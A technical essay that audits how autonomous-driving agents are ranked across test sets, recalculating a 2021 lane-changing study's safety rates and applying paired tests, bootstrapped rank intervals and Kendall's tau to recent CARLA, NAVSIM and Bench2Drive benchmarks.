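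It also gives the manufacturer much of the control over which scenarios count. *ADS* (2026), an April proposal from the engineering association SAE, would address this by letting assessors point out situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence, ask for tests of them, and vary the scenarios already tested to check that the results are representative. An assessor could then ask for pedestrian scenarios from a company that had reported only on slow cars.

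At a UNECE meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

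## A worked case: four lane-changing agents on two test sets

When Wang and colleagues tested four lane-changing agents in 2021, the order by safety rate depended on the test:

| Place | Random traffic | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D3QN, 97.6% | MOBIL, 99.5% |
| 2 | PPO, 97.2% | PPO, 99.3% |
| 3 | MOBIL, 96.0% | D3QN, 90.5% |
| 4 | A2C, 94.4% | A2C, 85.8% |

The four agents were small research programs, and which of them was best is now only of historical interest. The study is still worth auditing because it gives the number of collisions in each scenario class, so anyone can recalculate the rates and see what changed each agent's results between the two test sets.

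### The agents and their training

Each agent repeatedly chooses one of three commands: stay in lane, move left or move right. Other software has to control the speed.

MOBIL follows hand-written rules. To predict how hard each driver would accelerate or brake before and after a lane change, it uses the Intelligent Driver Model, which Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, give as

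acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + v∆v / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its driver's desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and ∆v the closing speed. The parameters are maximum acceleration a, comfortable braking b, minimum gap s₀, preferred time gap T, and an exponent δ that controls how acceleration falls as the car nears its desired speed. If a car is travelling at its desired speed of 60 km/h with a stationary car 50 metres ahead, and a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², s₀ = 2 metres and T = 1.5 seconds, the formula gives a deceleration of 6.3 m/s², compared with zero acceleration in an empty lane.

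MOBIL changes lanes only if neither its own car nor the car behind it in the new lane would have to brake harder than a safe limit. It also requires that

own gain + p × (gain of the new follower + gain of the old follower) > threshold

where a gain is the acceleration after the change minus the acceleration before it, and p is a courtesy factor. In the example, the agent's own gain is 6.3. If the new follower would have to brake at 1 m/s², nobody is behind in the old lane and p is 0.5, the sum is 5.8, so MOBIL would change lanes at any reasonable threshold.

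The other three agents learned by trial and error. D3QN, a form of deep Q-learning, estimates the long-run reward of each command and picks the command with the highest estimate. A2C (advantage actor-critic) learns a probability for each command and raises it when the command turns out better than expected. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also learns probabilities, but its training removes the incentive to change them much in a single update.

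The learned agents receive a 64 × 64 pixel overhead image of the road, covering 50 metres ahead and 25 metres behind. A still image doesn't show how fast the other cars are moving. MOBIL receives the true values of everything it needs, so its results reflect better information as well as different rules.

Wang and colleagues trained the three agents on a three-lane motorway in CARLA with 6 to 12 other cars in random positions. The agent's target speed was 60 km/h, while the other cars drove at 20 to 40 km/h and sometimes changed lanes unexpectedly. The agents therefore never encountered a stationary car in training.

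The training reward may explain why A2C hardly ever changed lanes. Each decision to stay in lane earned 0.2 × v/60 points, with v in km/h, while a lane change or a collision lost the agent one point. An agent stuck behind a car at 30 km/h earned 0.1 points per decision, and in a free lane at 60 km/h it would have earned 0.2. An agent that moved to the free lane therefore needed 11 further decisions to match the reward for staying behind the car, even if it reached 60 km/h at once. An agent could score quite well by staying in its lane. All three learned agents ended training with similar rewards, so the training results were a poor guide to how they would differ in the tests.

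During testing, Wang and colleagues also added "some basic rules" to the agents, similar to those in their group's earlier work. *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used a program that predicted the paths of the agent and the cars in the target lane. If any car would come too close, the program cancelled the lane change and the agent stayed in its lane. The 2019 agent did better with these rules than without them. The 2021 safety rates therefore reflect the learned agents and the added rules together, and the study does not report how much the rules contributed.

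### The two tests

The random test resembled the training traffic but was easier. The other cars stayed in their lanes, and there were 4 to 9 of them, because an agent in dense traffic can hardly change lanes.

For the fixed test, the researchers created 422 concrete scenarios by filling in parameter values for five logical classes from a 2020 industry standard. In class (c), the agent is behind another car on a three-lane road, with a car in the left lane and nothing in the right, and has to decide which way to go. In class (e), a stationary car suddenly appears on a two-lane road. The paper shows the other three classes only in a diagram.

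A scenario counted as safe if the agent's lane-changing caused no collision, and as a success if the agent was in a different lane at the end. In the table, the first number in each cell is the collisions and the second is the failed lane changes:

| Class | Scenarios | MOBIL | PPO | D3QN | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 5 / 6 |
| (b) | 30 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
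| (c) | 231 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 231 |
| (d) | 126 | 0 / 14 | 1 / 4 | 2 / 10 | 0 / 126 |
| (e) | 25 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 6 | 4 / 8 | 25 / 0 |
| Total | 422 | 2 / 15 | 3 / 12 | 40 / 18 | 60 / 363 |

The totals are sums of the published counts, and they reproduce the published safety and success rates.

### Why D3QN fell

Class (b) accounts for 30 of D3QN's 40 collisions. D3QN crashed in every scenario of that class, while MOBIL and PPO changed lanes safely in all of them, so the scenarios were passable.

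Without class (b), D3QN's safety rate on the fixed list would be 382 / 392 = 97.4%, almost the same as its 97.6% in random traffic. It would still rank third, behind MOBIL at 99.5% and PPO at 99.2%. Class (b) therefore explains nearly all of D3QN's lower score but not its lower rank. MOBIL and PPO overtook it because they had far fewer crashes on the fixed list than in random traffic.

The 30 crashes are also much weaker evidence than 30 independent failures would be. Each of the four agents crashed in either all of class (b) or none of it, so for these agents the 30 scenarios behaved like one scenario repeated 30 times. D3QN may have had a single fault that one run would have exposed. An engineer would still want to know that the fault persists across the class's whole range of values, but the overall rate counts it 30 times.

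The repetition in class (c) raises the agents' overall safety rates, because the class makes up 55% of the list and no agent crashed in it. If class (b) had contained the 231 scenarios and class (c) the 30, with the same failure rate in each class, D3QN's overall safety rate would have been 42.9%.

### Why A2C came last

In classes (c) and (d), A2C never finished in another lane and never crashed. Following the car ahead was evidently safe in all 357 of those scenarios. They make up 84.6% of the list, so almost all of A2C's 85.8% safety rate came from scenarios in which it did not change lanes, although the test was supposed to measure lane changing.

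The random test also gave A2C a safety rate only 3.2 percentage points below the best, although the agent rarely changed lanes. It averaged 0.02 lane changes per run, compared with 1.45 for MOBIL and about 2 for D3QN and PPO, and its average speed was 28.5 km/h, less than half its target. *LA-RL* (2025) describes a PPO agent that had a 94% success rate in light traffic with almost no lane changes and a low average speed, which the paper attributes mainly to passive car-following. A safety rate for lane changes needs an accompanying measure of progress, because an agent can score well by staying in its lane.

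A2C rarely changed lanes but still crashed in 5.6% of the random runs. Even if every lane change had ended in a crash, more than half of its crashes would have happened without a lane change. The speed control may have failed to stop the car in time, or other cars may have run into it. The published figures don't distinguish between these causes.

A2C crashed in all 25 runs in class (e), but the table shows no failed lane changes there, which by the study's definition means that it finished every run in a different lane. It may have swerved too late, or it may have stayed in its lane until the impact with the stationary car pushed it across the line. A crashed run can also count as a failed lane change, because in class (a) A2C had five collisions and six failed lane changes in only ten scenarios, so at least one run had both.

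Staying in lane in class (e) did not always end in a crash. PPO finished six runs in its original lane and had only two collisions in the whole class, so it must have avoided the stationary car in at least four of those six. A recording of one A2C run would probably show what went wrong.

### Can different weights restore the random ranking?

The published safety rate for the fixed list is a pooled rate. Here are the published rates again, followed by recalculations from the class counts with other weights:

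| Safety rate | MOBIL | PPO | D3QN | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic (published) | 96.0% | 97.2% | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Fixed list (published) | 99.5% | 99.3% | 90.5% | 85.8% |
| Without class (b) | 99.5% | 99.2% | 97.4% | 92.3% |
| Without class (c) | 99.0% | 98.4% | 79.1% | 68.6% |
| Sizes of (b) and (c) exchanged | 99.5% | 99.3% | 42.9% | 38.2% |
| Each class counts equally | 98.4% | 98.2% | 68.5% | 50.0% |

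D3QN, for example, has failure rates of 40%, 100%, 0%, 1.6% and 16% in the five scenario classes. Their mean is 31.5%, so its class-averaged safety rate is 68.5%.

D3QN's score ranges from 42.9% to 97.4% in these recalculations, but it is third every time. No choice of weights could put it first, because PPO has no more collisions than D3QN in any class, and MOBIL has no more than PPO. At most, the three could tie. D3QN's lead in random traffic must therefore have come from chance or from something that these 422 scenarios do not contain.

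Weighting the classes differently could change only the order of the bottom two agents, A2C and D3QN. A2C's collision rate is 1.6 percentage points lower than D3QN's in class (d) but 84 points higher in class (e), so A2C could rank above D3QN only if class (d) were at least 53 times as common as class (e). That is quite possible on a real road, where stationary cars seldom appear suddenly. An exposure-weighted rate could therefore favor A2C even though it crashed every time a stationary car appeared.

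MOBIL leads PPO by one collision, in class (d). Both were much safer than the other two agents on the fixed list's scenarios, but one collision is too small a difference to rank MOBIL above PPO, especially if repeated runs might give different results.

### Successful lane changes that ended in a crash

A2C's published success rate on the fixed list is 14.0%, or 59 of 422 scenarios. The 59 successes include all 30 of its runs in class (b) and all 25 in class (e), although it crashed in all 55 of those runs.

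This happens because the success rate subtracts only failed lane changes. A car that hits another vehicle but finishes in a different lane has "succeeded". The class counts allow a stricter measure, the share of scenarios in which the agent changed lanes without a collision. Where an agent had both collisions and failed lane changes in a class, the table doesn't show how many runs had both, so some results are ranges:

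| Agent | Published success rate | Changed lanes without a collision (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 97.2% | 96.4% to 97.2% |
| MOBIL | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| D3QN | 95.7% | 86.3% to 87.7% |
| A2C | 14.0% | 0% to 0.9% |

The agents' ranking stays the same, but the published figures show D3QN within a percentage point of MOBIL when the real gap is eight to ten points. On the stricter measure, PPO is also slightly ahead of MOBIL, which refused 14 lane changes in class (d). This supports the paper's conclusion that PPO performed best overall, though its lead is only two to five scenarios out of 422.

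### How firm is the random ranking?

Wang and colleagues do not state how many random runs each agent made. If all four agents made the same number of runs, that number must be at least 248 to produce 97.6%, 97.2%, 96.0% and 94.4% after rounding. The smallest round number that fits is 250, which gives all four percentages exactly. Larger numbers such as 500 and 1,000 also fit, so 250 is an inference.

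With 250 runs each, the results and their 95% Wilson intervals would be:

| Agent | Crashes | Crash rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 6 | 2.4% | 1.1% to 5.1% |
| PPO | 7 | 2.8% | 1.4% to 5.7% |
| MOBIL | 10 | 4.0% | 2.2% to 7.2% |
| A2C | 14 | 5.6% | 3.4% to 9.2% |

D3QN would have one fewer crash than PPO. Even the gap between D3QN in first place and A2C in last would not be significant at the 5% level. If those two agents were equally safe and had 20 crashes between them, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 11% of the time. A large gap is even more likely when the two agents compared are the best and worst of four. With four equally safe agents at this average crash rate, the best and worst would differ by eight or more crashes in over a quarter of such tests.

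With 500 runs each, D3QN would crash about 12 times and A2C about 28, a significant difference. D3QN's lead over PPO would not be significant even with 1,000 runs each. If the true crash rates were 2.4% for D3QN and 2.8% for PPO, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 25,000 runs per agent.

The study therefore gives little evidence that D3QN was the safest agent in random traffic, but much better evidence that it had a serious weakness in class (b). The random test contained either no class (b) scenarios or too few to affect the results. A developer who had seen only that test would have chosen D3QN and missed the weakness.

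The agents may also have faced different traffic, which adds to the uncertainty. The study used CARLA 0.9.9, but CARLA didn't introduce a mode in which the same seed produces exactly the same traffic until version 0.9.11 (*What better way to round off the year*, 2020). Even if the researchers stored the starting positions, the cars might still have moved differently from one agent's run to the next.

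Some of the random runs may also have started with cars so close together that no agent could have avoided a crash. MOBIL crashed in 4.0% of these ordinary-looking runs, compared with 0.5% of the fixed scenarios, some of which were designed to be difficult. The random runs averaged 389 metres, so it crashed about once every ten kilometres. Kesting and colleagues note that traffic models of this kind assume that drivers avoid collisions, and that the collisions which still occur in simulations, because of unstable models or the physics of motion, have no explanatory value.

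If that were true of 2% of the runs, D3QN's avoidable crash rate would be 0.4% and A2C's 3.6%, a ninefold difference instead of a little over twofold. If all four agents faced the same stored traffic, a tester could look for runs in which every agent crashes and check whether those crashes were avoidable.

A2C crashed more often than MOBIL per run but less often per hour. Successful runs took an average of 62.4 seconds for A2C and 35.3 for MOBIL. Dividing crashes per run by these times gives roughly 3.2 crashes per hour for A2C and 4.1 for MOBIL. The figures are approximate because the times leave out the crashed runs. Crashes per run is the fairer measure for this test, since an agent shouldn't get credit for taking longer to cover the same road.

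### Separating randomness from difficulty

This study does not show that random and fixed tests favour different agents, because the two tests also differed in almost every other way. The random test had 4 to 9 other cars moving at 20 to 40 km/h, much as in training. The fixed test used chosen arrangements of a few cars, including a stationary car, which the random traffic could not produce. Any of these differences could have changed the agents' ranking on its own.

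*Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) comes closer to changing randomness alone. It compared MOBIL with two learned agents, with and without noise, and gave all three the same noisy scenarios. MOBIL earned the highest reward without noise. With noise, the learned agent trained in unpredictable traffic beat it, but the one trained among cars with simpler behaviour did not. Randomness can therefore change a ranking, but the experiment measured reward, not crashes. The noise also made the task harder, which drawing scenarios at random does not necessarily do.

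An experiment that separated the two effects would need four tests:

| | Fixed list | New random draws |
|---|---|---|
| **Motorway traffic as in the random test** | Store one set of random draws and reuse it | Draw new traffic |
| **The five classes** | Use the existing 422 scenarios | Draw values from the same ranges, with the same number of scenarios per class |

The two tests in each row use the same kind of traffic, so comparing them shows the effect of fixing the scenarios. In the top row, any difference should be due to chance, unless someone has used the stored draws to improve an agent. In the bottom row, a difference could also arise because the 422 scenarios are unevenly spread over their ranges. The two tests in the right-hand column both use random draws, so comparing them shows the effect of the traffic and hazards.

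The published counts suggest that the hazards matter far more than randomness. D3QN crashed at all 30 points of class (b) and at none of the 231 points of class (c), so random points from the same ranges would probably give much the same results. About 170 independent runs per test would detect a fall as large as D3QN's, from 97.6% to 90.5%, with 80% power. Randomness is not the cause if the fall appears between the rows and not between the columns.

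To find out which hazard is responsible, a tester could then add hazards to the random traffic one at a time, starting with a stationary car because the agents had never met one in training. If A2C's crash rate jumped and D3QN's barely changed, that would agree with the results for class (e). The hazard in class (b) would need its own test, because a stationary car is unlikely to explain D3QN's main weakness.

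All four agents should face the same draws, which is easier to arrange in later versions of CARLA. The tester should record the number of runs, the seeds and every collision. Wang and colleagues published the code for their environment, so others can build on it. The study gives only one set of results per training method, and a D3QN trained from a different seed might pass class (b) without a crash.

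## Changes of rank in recent benchmarks, and how to test a ranking

In the 2021 lane-changing study, D3QN's first place in random traffic may have depended on a single crash. Newer benchmarks test stronger agents in more varied scenarios, but their rankings also change from one test to the next. Before looking for the cause of a change, a tester should check which places in each ranking the results support.

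### Comparing two agents scenario by scenario

When two agents have driven the same scenarios with the same seeds, the tester can use McNemar's test, which ignores every scenario that both agents pass or both fail, and counts only those in which exactly one of them fails. Here are invented results for two agents on 200 scenarios:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 168 | 15 |
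| **A fails** | 5 | 12 |

Agent A fails 17 scenarios and agent B fails 27. In 20 scenarios only one of them fails, and in 15 of those it is B. If the agents were equally good, each of the 20 would be a coin toss, so the chance of a split at least this uneven is

p = 2 × [C(20, 0) + C(20, 1) + … + C(20, 5)] / 2²⁰ = 4.1%

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k scenarios out of 20. If the tester ignored the pairing and compared 8.5% with 13.5% as two separate samples, p would be about 11%. The size of the difference matters as well as its significance. With b scenarios that only A fails, c that only B fails and n in total, the difference and its 95% interval are

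(c − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

which here gives 5.0 ± 4.3 percentage points.

The agents must differ on at least six scenarios before p can fall below 5%, because even a five-to-none split gives p = 6.3%. The test also assumes that scenarios are independent, which the 30 near-copies in class (b) of the lane-changing study are not. When agents repeat each scenario, the tester should average each agent's repeats and compare the averages. Simulator noise makes the test less sensitive but does not bias it.

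A table of seven agents contains 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about one false difference on average. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 5%/21, the next with 5%/20 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The first limit is 0.24%, and meeting it requires a split of at least ten to none.

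### An interval for each rank

Suppose a third agent, C, fails 33 of the same 200 scenarios, which come from four classes of 50. C fails 19 scenarios that A passes, and A fails 3 that C passes. C fails 14 scenarios that B passes, and B fails 8 that C passes.

Bootstrapping within each class gives an interval for each agent's rank. Each of 10,000 redraws takes 50 scenarios from every class, with repeats allowed, and keeps the three agents' results for each scenario together. The agents are then ranked on the new set. An agent's 95% interval is the range of its ranks after the lowest and highest 2.5% are dropped. A comes first in more than 98% of the redraws, and B finishes ahead of C in about 88%.

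In the paired tests, only A's lead over C is significant after Holm's correction, because p is 4.1% for A against B and the limit for that pair is 2.5%. An agent's best possible place is one plus the number of agents that significantly beat it, and its worst is the total number of agents minus the number it significantly beats.

| Agent | Failures in 200 | Places from redraws | Places from corrected tests |
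|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 27 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 33 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |

The redraws don't correct for the number of comparisons, and their intervals can be too narrow when agents are nearly tied. They are suitable for a quick check of a ranking, but the corrected tests are the better standard for claiming that A is the safest of the three, and their results don't support that claim.

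### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same agents, pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The four lane-changing agents form six pairs. The three pairs that include A2C have the same order in random traffic as on the fixed list, and the other three are reversed, so tau is 0.

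With so few agents, even perfect agreement is weak evidence, since two random orders of four agents have a 1 in 24 chance of matching. Tau also counts a swap between two nearly tied agents as heavily as a swap between the best and the worst. The tau between two repeats of one benchmark with new seeds is a useful baseline. If it is only 0.8, a tau of 0.8 between two benchmarks doesn't show that they disagree.

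### Two scores from the same runs

Bulat and colleagues showed in their November 2026 failure-boundary study that CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the completed share of the route by the penalties, can reward an agent for pushing through an obstacle.

The study tested seven driving agents on seven families of CARLA scenarios. Each family is a logical class in which one measured factor varies, such as the width of the gap between two parked cars. A family has 10 to 14 variants, and agents drove each variant with three traffic seeds. The rule-based expert did not drive one family, and PlanT 2.0 did not drive another.

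Commitment is the probability that an agent attempts the passage, and competence is the probability that it gets through without touching anything. Each has a failure boundary, the point where the probability crosses one half. At the gap between the parked cars, the agent TFv6 has a boundary of 2.82 metres for commitment and 2.84 metres for competence, so it attempts almost exactly the gaps it can pass. BridgeDrive attempts every gap, even a completely closed one, but passes cleanly only from 2.90 metres.

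A third measure, decision accuracy, depends on whether the agent should have gone at all:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes where the way is open + share of stops where it is blocked)

Bulat and colleagues also tested a warehouse robot among stacks of cartons. It passed cleanly in 11 of 35 runs at open gaps and stopped in all 15 runs at blocked ones, so its decision accuracy, the mean of the two rates, was (0.31 + 1)/2 = 0.66. After further training, it passed cleanly in all 35 open-gap runs but drove into the stacks in all 15 blocked runs. Its decision accuracy fell to 0.50, the same as that of an agent that always stops.

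The agents' averages come from the three driving families in which stopping is sometimes right. One is the gap between parked cars, and the other two are left turns across oncoming traffic.

| Agent | Driving score | Decision accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 79.8 | 0.74 | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 to 0.68 |
| PlanT 2.0 (first of three versions) | 72.6 | 0.56 | 0.50 to 0.61 |
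| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.35 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.36 |
| TF++ | 59.5 | 0.49 | 0.41 to 0.57 |

BridgeDrive ranks fourth on driving score and last on decision accuracy, and TF++ does the reverse. Five of the 21 pairs of agents change order between the two metrics, so Kendall's tau is 0.52. The scoring rule caused these reversals, because both scores come from the same runs, except that decision accuracy leaves out some borderline traffic gaps.

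The runs at blocked gaps explain much of the difference. TF++ stopped in all 12 of its runs there, while BridgeDrive and SimLingo never stopped. SimLingo still had the highest average driving score there, 52.2, compared with 37.8 to 40.6 for the agents that always stopped. BridgeDrive averaged only 36.1, so pushing through does not always lead to a higher score.

A ranking also depends on how much weight each scenario class gets. Over all the parked-car runs, SimLingo leads TF++ by 67.8 to 65.6. TF++ is ahead by 2.6 points at open gaps, and SimLingo is ahead by 11.6 at blocked gaps. The two would tie if blocked gaps made up 2.6 / (2.6 + 11.6), or 18%, of the runs. Blocked gaps make up a third of the runs in this family, but they would be much rarer on most roads.

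### How firm the order is

The intervals for the expert and TFv6 overlap slightly, as do those for TFv6 and PlanT 2.0, so Bulat and colleagues advise caution about the order at the top. This is too cautious for the expert's lead, because two 95% intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is significant. Judging from the interval widths, the expert's lead of 0.14 over TFv6 has a margin of error of about 0.10. TFv6's lead of 0.04 over PlanT 2.0 is well within the margin of error.

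The ranks in the middle of the table are even less certain. The three trained versions of PlanT 2.0 have decision accuracies of 0.56, 0.50 and 0.47, so TF++, with 0.49, would rank above one of them and below the other two. The version with 0.50 passed every open gap and never stopped at a blocked one. Its results never varied within either type of gap, so its bootstrap interval has zero width.

Decision accuracy also depends on two constants in the labels. Bulat and colleagues count a gap between obstacles as blocked if it is narrower than 2.30 metres, although the car is 1.84 metres wide, and they require a half-second margin in oncoming traffic. They varied the time margin from zero to one second and, separately, counted a 2.07-metre gap as open. The expert stayed first, TFv6 stayed second, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive stayed at the bottom, but the agents in between changed places.

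The choice of families may matter more than either constant. Two of the three families in the average are left turns across traffic, so they carry two thirds of the weight. The average excludes a family in which a vending machine and two bins stand at the roadside, because the way is always open and stopping is never right. In that family, TFv6 failed to proceed in 20 of its 36 runs, while TF++ passed all 36 cleanly.

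The result of a paired test of these agents depends on what counts as a scenario. TF++ stopped in all 12 blocked runs and SimLingo in none. If each run is a scenario, p is 0.05%, which is strong evidence that the agents differ at those gaps. But the 12 runs cover only four widths, and counting each width once gives a split of four to none and a p of 12.5%, so a claim about blocked gaps in general would need more variants.

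### The same width, different obstacles

Two of the families measure the same thing, the narrowest space an agent can drive through cleanly. In one, the obstacles are parked cars. In the other, they are a vending machine and street barriers. For the five agents that drive from sensor data, the approximate limits are:

| Agent | Between parked cars | Between machine and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 2.51 m | 2.85 m |
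| TF++ | 2.79 m | 2.69 m |
| TFv6 | 2.84 m | 2.69 m |
| BridgeDrive | 2.90 m | 2.77 m |
| SimLingo | 3.38 m | 2.44 m |

SimLingo gets through the narrowest space of any agent in one scenario family and needs the widest in the other. HiP-AD does the opposite. Of the ten pairs of agents, seven reverse their order, two keep it and one is tied in the second column, which gives a tau of −0.5. The agents in the middle are only a few centimetres apart, too little for three runs per width to resolve, but the reversal between SimLingo and HiP-AD involves much larger differences.

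The measure of success was the same here, so the choice of scenarios changed the order. A tester who had used only one of these families might have concluded that SimLingo was the best or the worst at judging narrow gaps, depending on which one.

### Critical situations and long routes

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* compares two very different tests of the agents InterFuser, Transfuser, MILE and LMDrive. In critical configuration testing, a program calculates the tightest distances at which a safe manoeuvre is still possible and places the cars at and around them. The CARLA Leaderboard uses long routes with 100 to 200 background cars in random positions and adds hazards along the way. These are the driving scores on four sets of Leaderboard routes:

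| Agent | Town05 Long | Longest6 | NEAT | Langauto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 57.6 | 55.8 | 79.5 | 76.9 |
| Transfuser | 49.1 | 51.2 | 76.1 | 73.7 |
| MILE | 10.0 | 19.3 | 65.9 | 57.0 |
| LMDrive | 27.1 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 31.3 |

InterFuser and Transfuser keep their places on all four. MILE and LMDrive swap places depending on the routes, though their scores on Longest6 are nearly equal. There, MILE completed 91% of the distance but had so many violations that its average penalty factor was 0.21. LMDrive had a factor of 0.81 but completed only 24% of the distance and often left the assigned route.

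Critical configuration testing gives a verdict for each situation but no overall score, so there is no second ranking and tau cannot be calculated. The two methods' results still differ on where the agents are dangerous. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* reports that the Leaderboard recorded no merging accidents for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, whereas the critical tests found them for all four agents. In one set of merges, InterFuser drove both cars. One approached at 4 metres per second while the other was 7.5 metres from the merge point. They could have merged safely, but in 64 of 65 runs the second car ran into the first.

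The Leaderboard revealed faults that the critical tests missed. InterFuser often stops far short of a red light and waits through several cycles until it runs out of time.

The study gives two reasons. First, the Leaderboard places traffic without calculating which positions would be critical, so it rarely produces a difficult merge. Second, the scoring rule deducts points for an accident even if the agent did not cause it or could not have avoided it. Background cars caused 25 of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic. Transfuser was at fault in 37 and each of the other three agents in 14, yet Transfuser came second on every set of routes.

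Li and colleagues, from the same research group, use "false rejection" to mean failing an agent in a situation that nobody could have handled. They argue that unavoidable accidents distort the Leaderboard scores. That is plausible for some of MILE's losses, because some pedestrians and cyclists walked or rode into the side of its car. But MILE collided with pedestrians or cyclists in nearly half of certain crossing scenarios, while the other agents usually had accidents in fewer than 10% of them, so most of MILE's collisions there were probably avoidable.

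Replayed traffic also makes it harder to assign blame. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recorded drives as simulations in which other road users react. Replaying the recorded traffic instead produced too many collisions overall, but too few that were the agent's fault.

### Four-second plans and complete drives

NAVSIM is a cheaper kind of benchmark. The agent makes one four-second plan for a recorded scene, and the other road users carry on as they did in the recording. For each plan, NAVSIM calculates

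score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

with every term between 0 and 1. A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress gets (5 + 2 + 4)/12 = 0.92.

To find out whether these scores predict complete drives in Bench2Drive, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight agents:

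| Agent | NAVSIM | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.02 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.77 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.86 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.71 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 59.95 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.81 |

Three of the 28 pairs are reversed. DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swap places, and SafeDrive falls behind both VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt. Tau is therefore (25 − 3)/28 = 0.79. This agreement is much better than that of older measures, which check how closely a plan follows the human driver's path and had no significant correlation with the driving score. But all three reversals are among the top five, for which tau is only 0.4, so NAVSIM is more reliable for separating strong agents from weak ones than for identifying the best of the strong ones.

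Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to excessive caution, because Bench2Drive penalizes slow driving. Their own data make this doubtful. SafeDrive scores better than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and progress, so no reweighting of these measures could put it behind them. The Bench2Drive rules used for the table also exclude slow driving from the driving score. More likely causes are situations that a four-second plan doesn't cover, small differences between the versions of an agent tested on each benchmark, and noise.

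It is unclear how much of the difference in scores is noise. The study puts the variation between seeds at about five points for a single agent. If that is a standard deviation, the difference between two agents has a standard deviation of about seven points, and chance could explain all three reversals, whose gaps are 6 to 9 points. But Gerstenecker and colleagues found a standard deviation of only 1.7 points between three trainings of PlanT 2.0 on Bench2Drive. If the variation is that small, the gaps would be hard to explain by chance.

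Scores reported under the same benchmark name can follow different scoring rules. Hydra-NeXt has a driving score of 65.89 under rules that multiply in a penalty for slow driving, and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own rules, which report speed separately and allow more time. Entering the lower score in the table by mistake would put Hydra-NeXt behind SafeDrive and remove one of the three reversals.

The order of two agents can also depend on the rules. UniAD scores 37.72 to VAD's 39.42 under the stricter rules, but 45.81 to VAD's 42.35 under the others. The gap in success rate is one route out of 220 under one set of rules and three under the other, so noise could easily explain the swap.

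### Familiar and altered routes

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran every agent on Fail2Drive's pairs of standard and altered routes with three seeds. The success rates of the seven learned agents were:

| Agent | Standard routes | Altered routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
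| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |

The average relative fall of 22.8% corresponds to 15 percentage points. Three of the 21 pairs of agents change order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.71. TF++ overtakes PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo, and HiP-AD overtakes SimLingo.

The change of scenario clearly lowered the scores and brought the four leading agents closer together. It is less certain that their order changed. On the altered routes, the first and fourth are only 6.1 points apart, and TF++ leads PlanT 2.0 by 3.1. Even if all 300 runs per agent were independent, the standard error of that lead would be about 4 points. A paired test on the individual routes could be more sensitive.

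The weights also affect which agent ranks first. Gerstenecker and colleagues divide the altered routes into four groups and score agents on each by combining driving score and success rate. PlanT 2.0 leads where the agent must slow down for something unfamiliar, such as an animal, with 86.6 against 77.0 for TF++. SimLingo leads where the agent must steer around an unfamiliar obstacle. TF++ leads in the other two groups, where the agent must behave unusually or ignore a distraction. If the slowing-down group had about half the total weight and the others shared the rest equally, PlanT 2.0 would tie with TF++.

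In pairs where a wall or a row of trucks blocks the whole road, the matching standard route has no hazard, so these pairs do not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

PlanT 2.0 also changes places with the rule-based expert that supplied its training examples. In their paper on the agent, Gerstenecker and colleagues compare the two on three sets of routes:

| Routes | PlanT 2.0 | Expert |
|---|---|---|
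| Longest6 v2 | 74.7 | 73 |
| Bench2Drive | 92.4 | 97.0 |
| CARLA validation routes | 28.6 | 61.6 |

PlanT 2.0 most likely catches up with the expert on Longest6 v2 because that benchmark leaves out the harder hazards of the other two. Its lead of 1.7 points is too small to show that it is better than the expert, since its score varied by 1.1 points between training runs.

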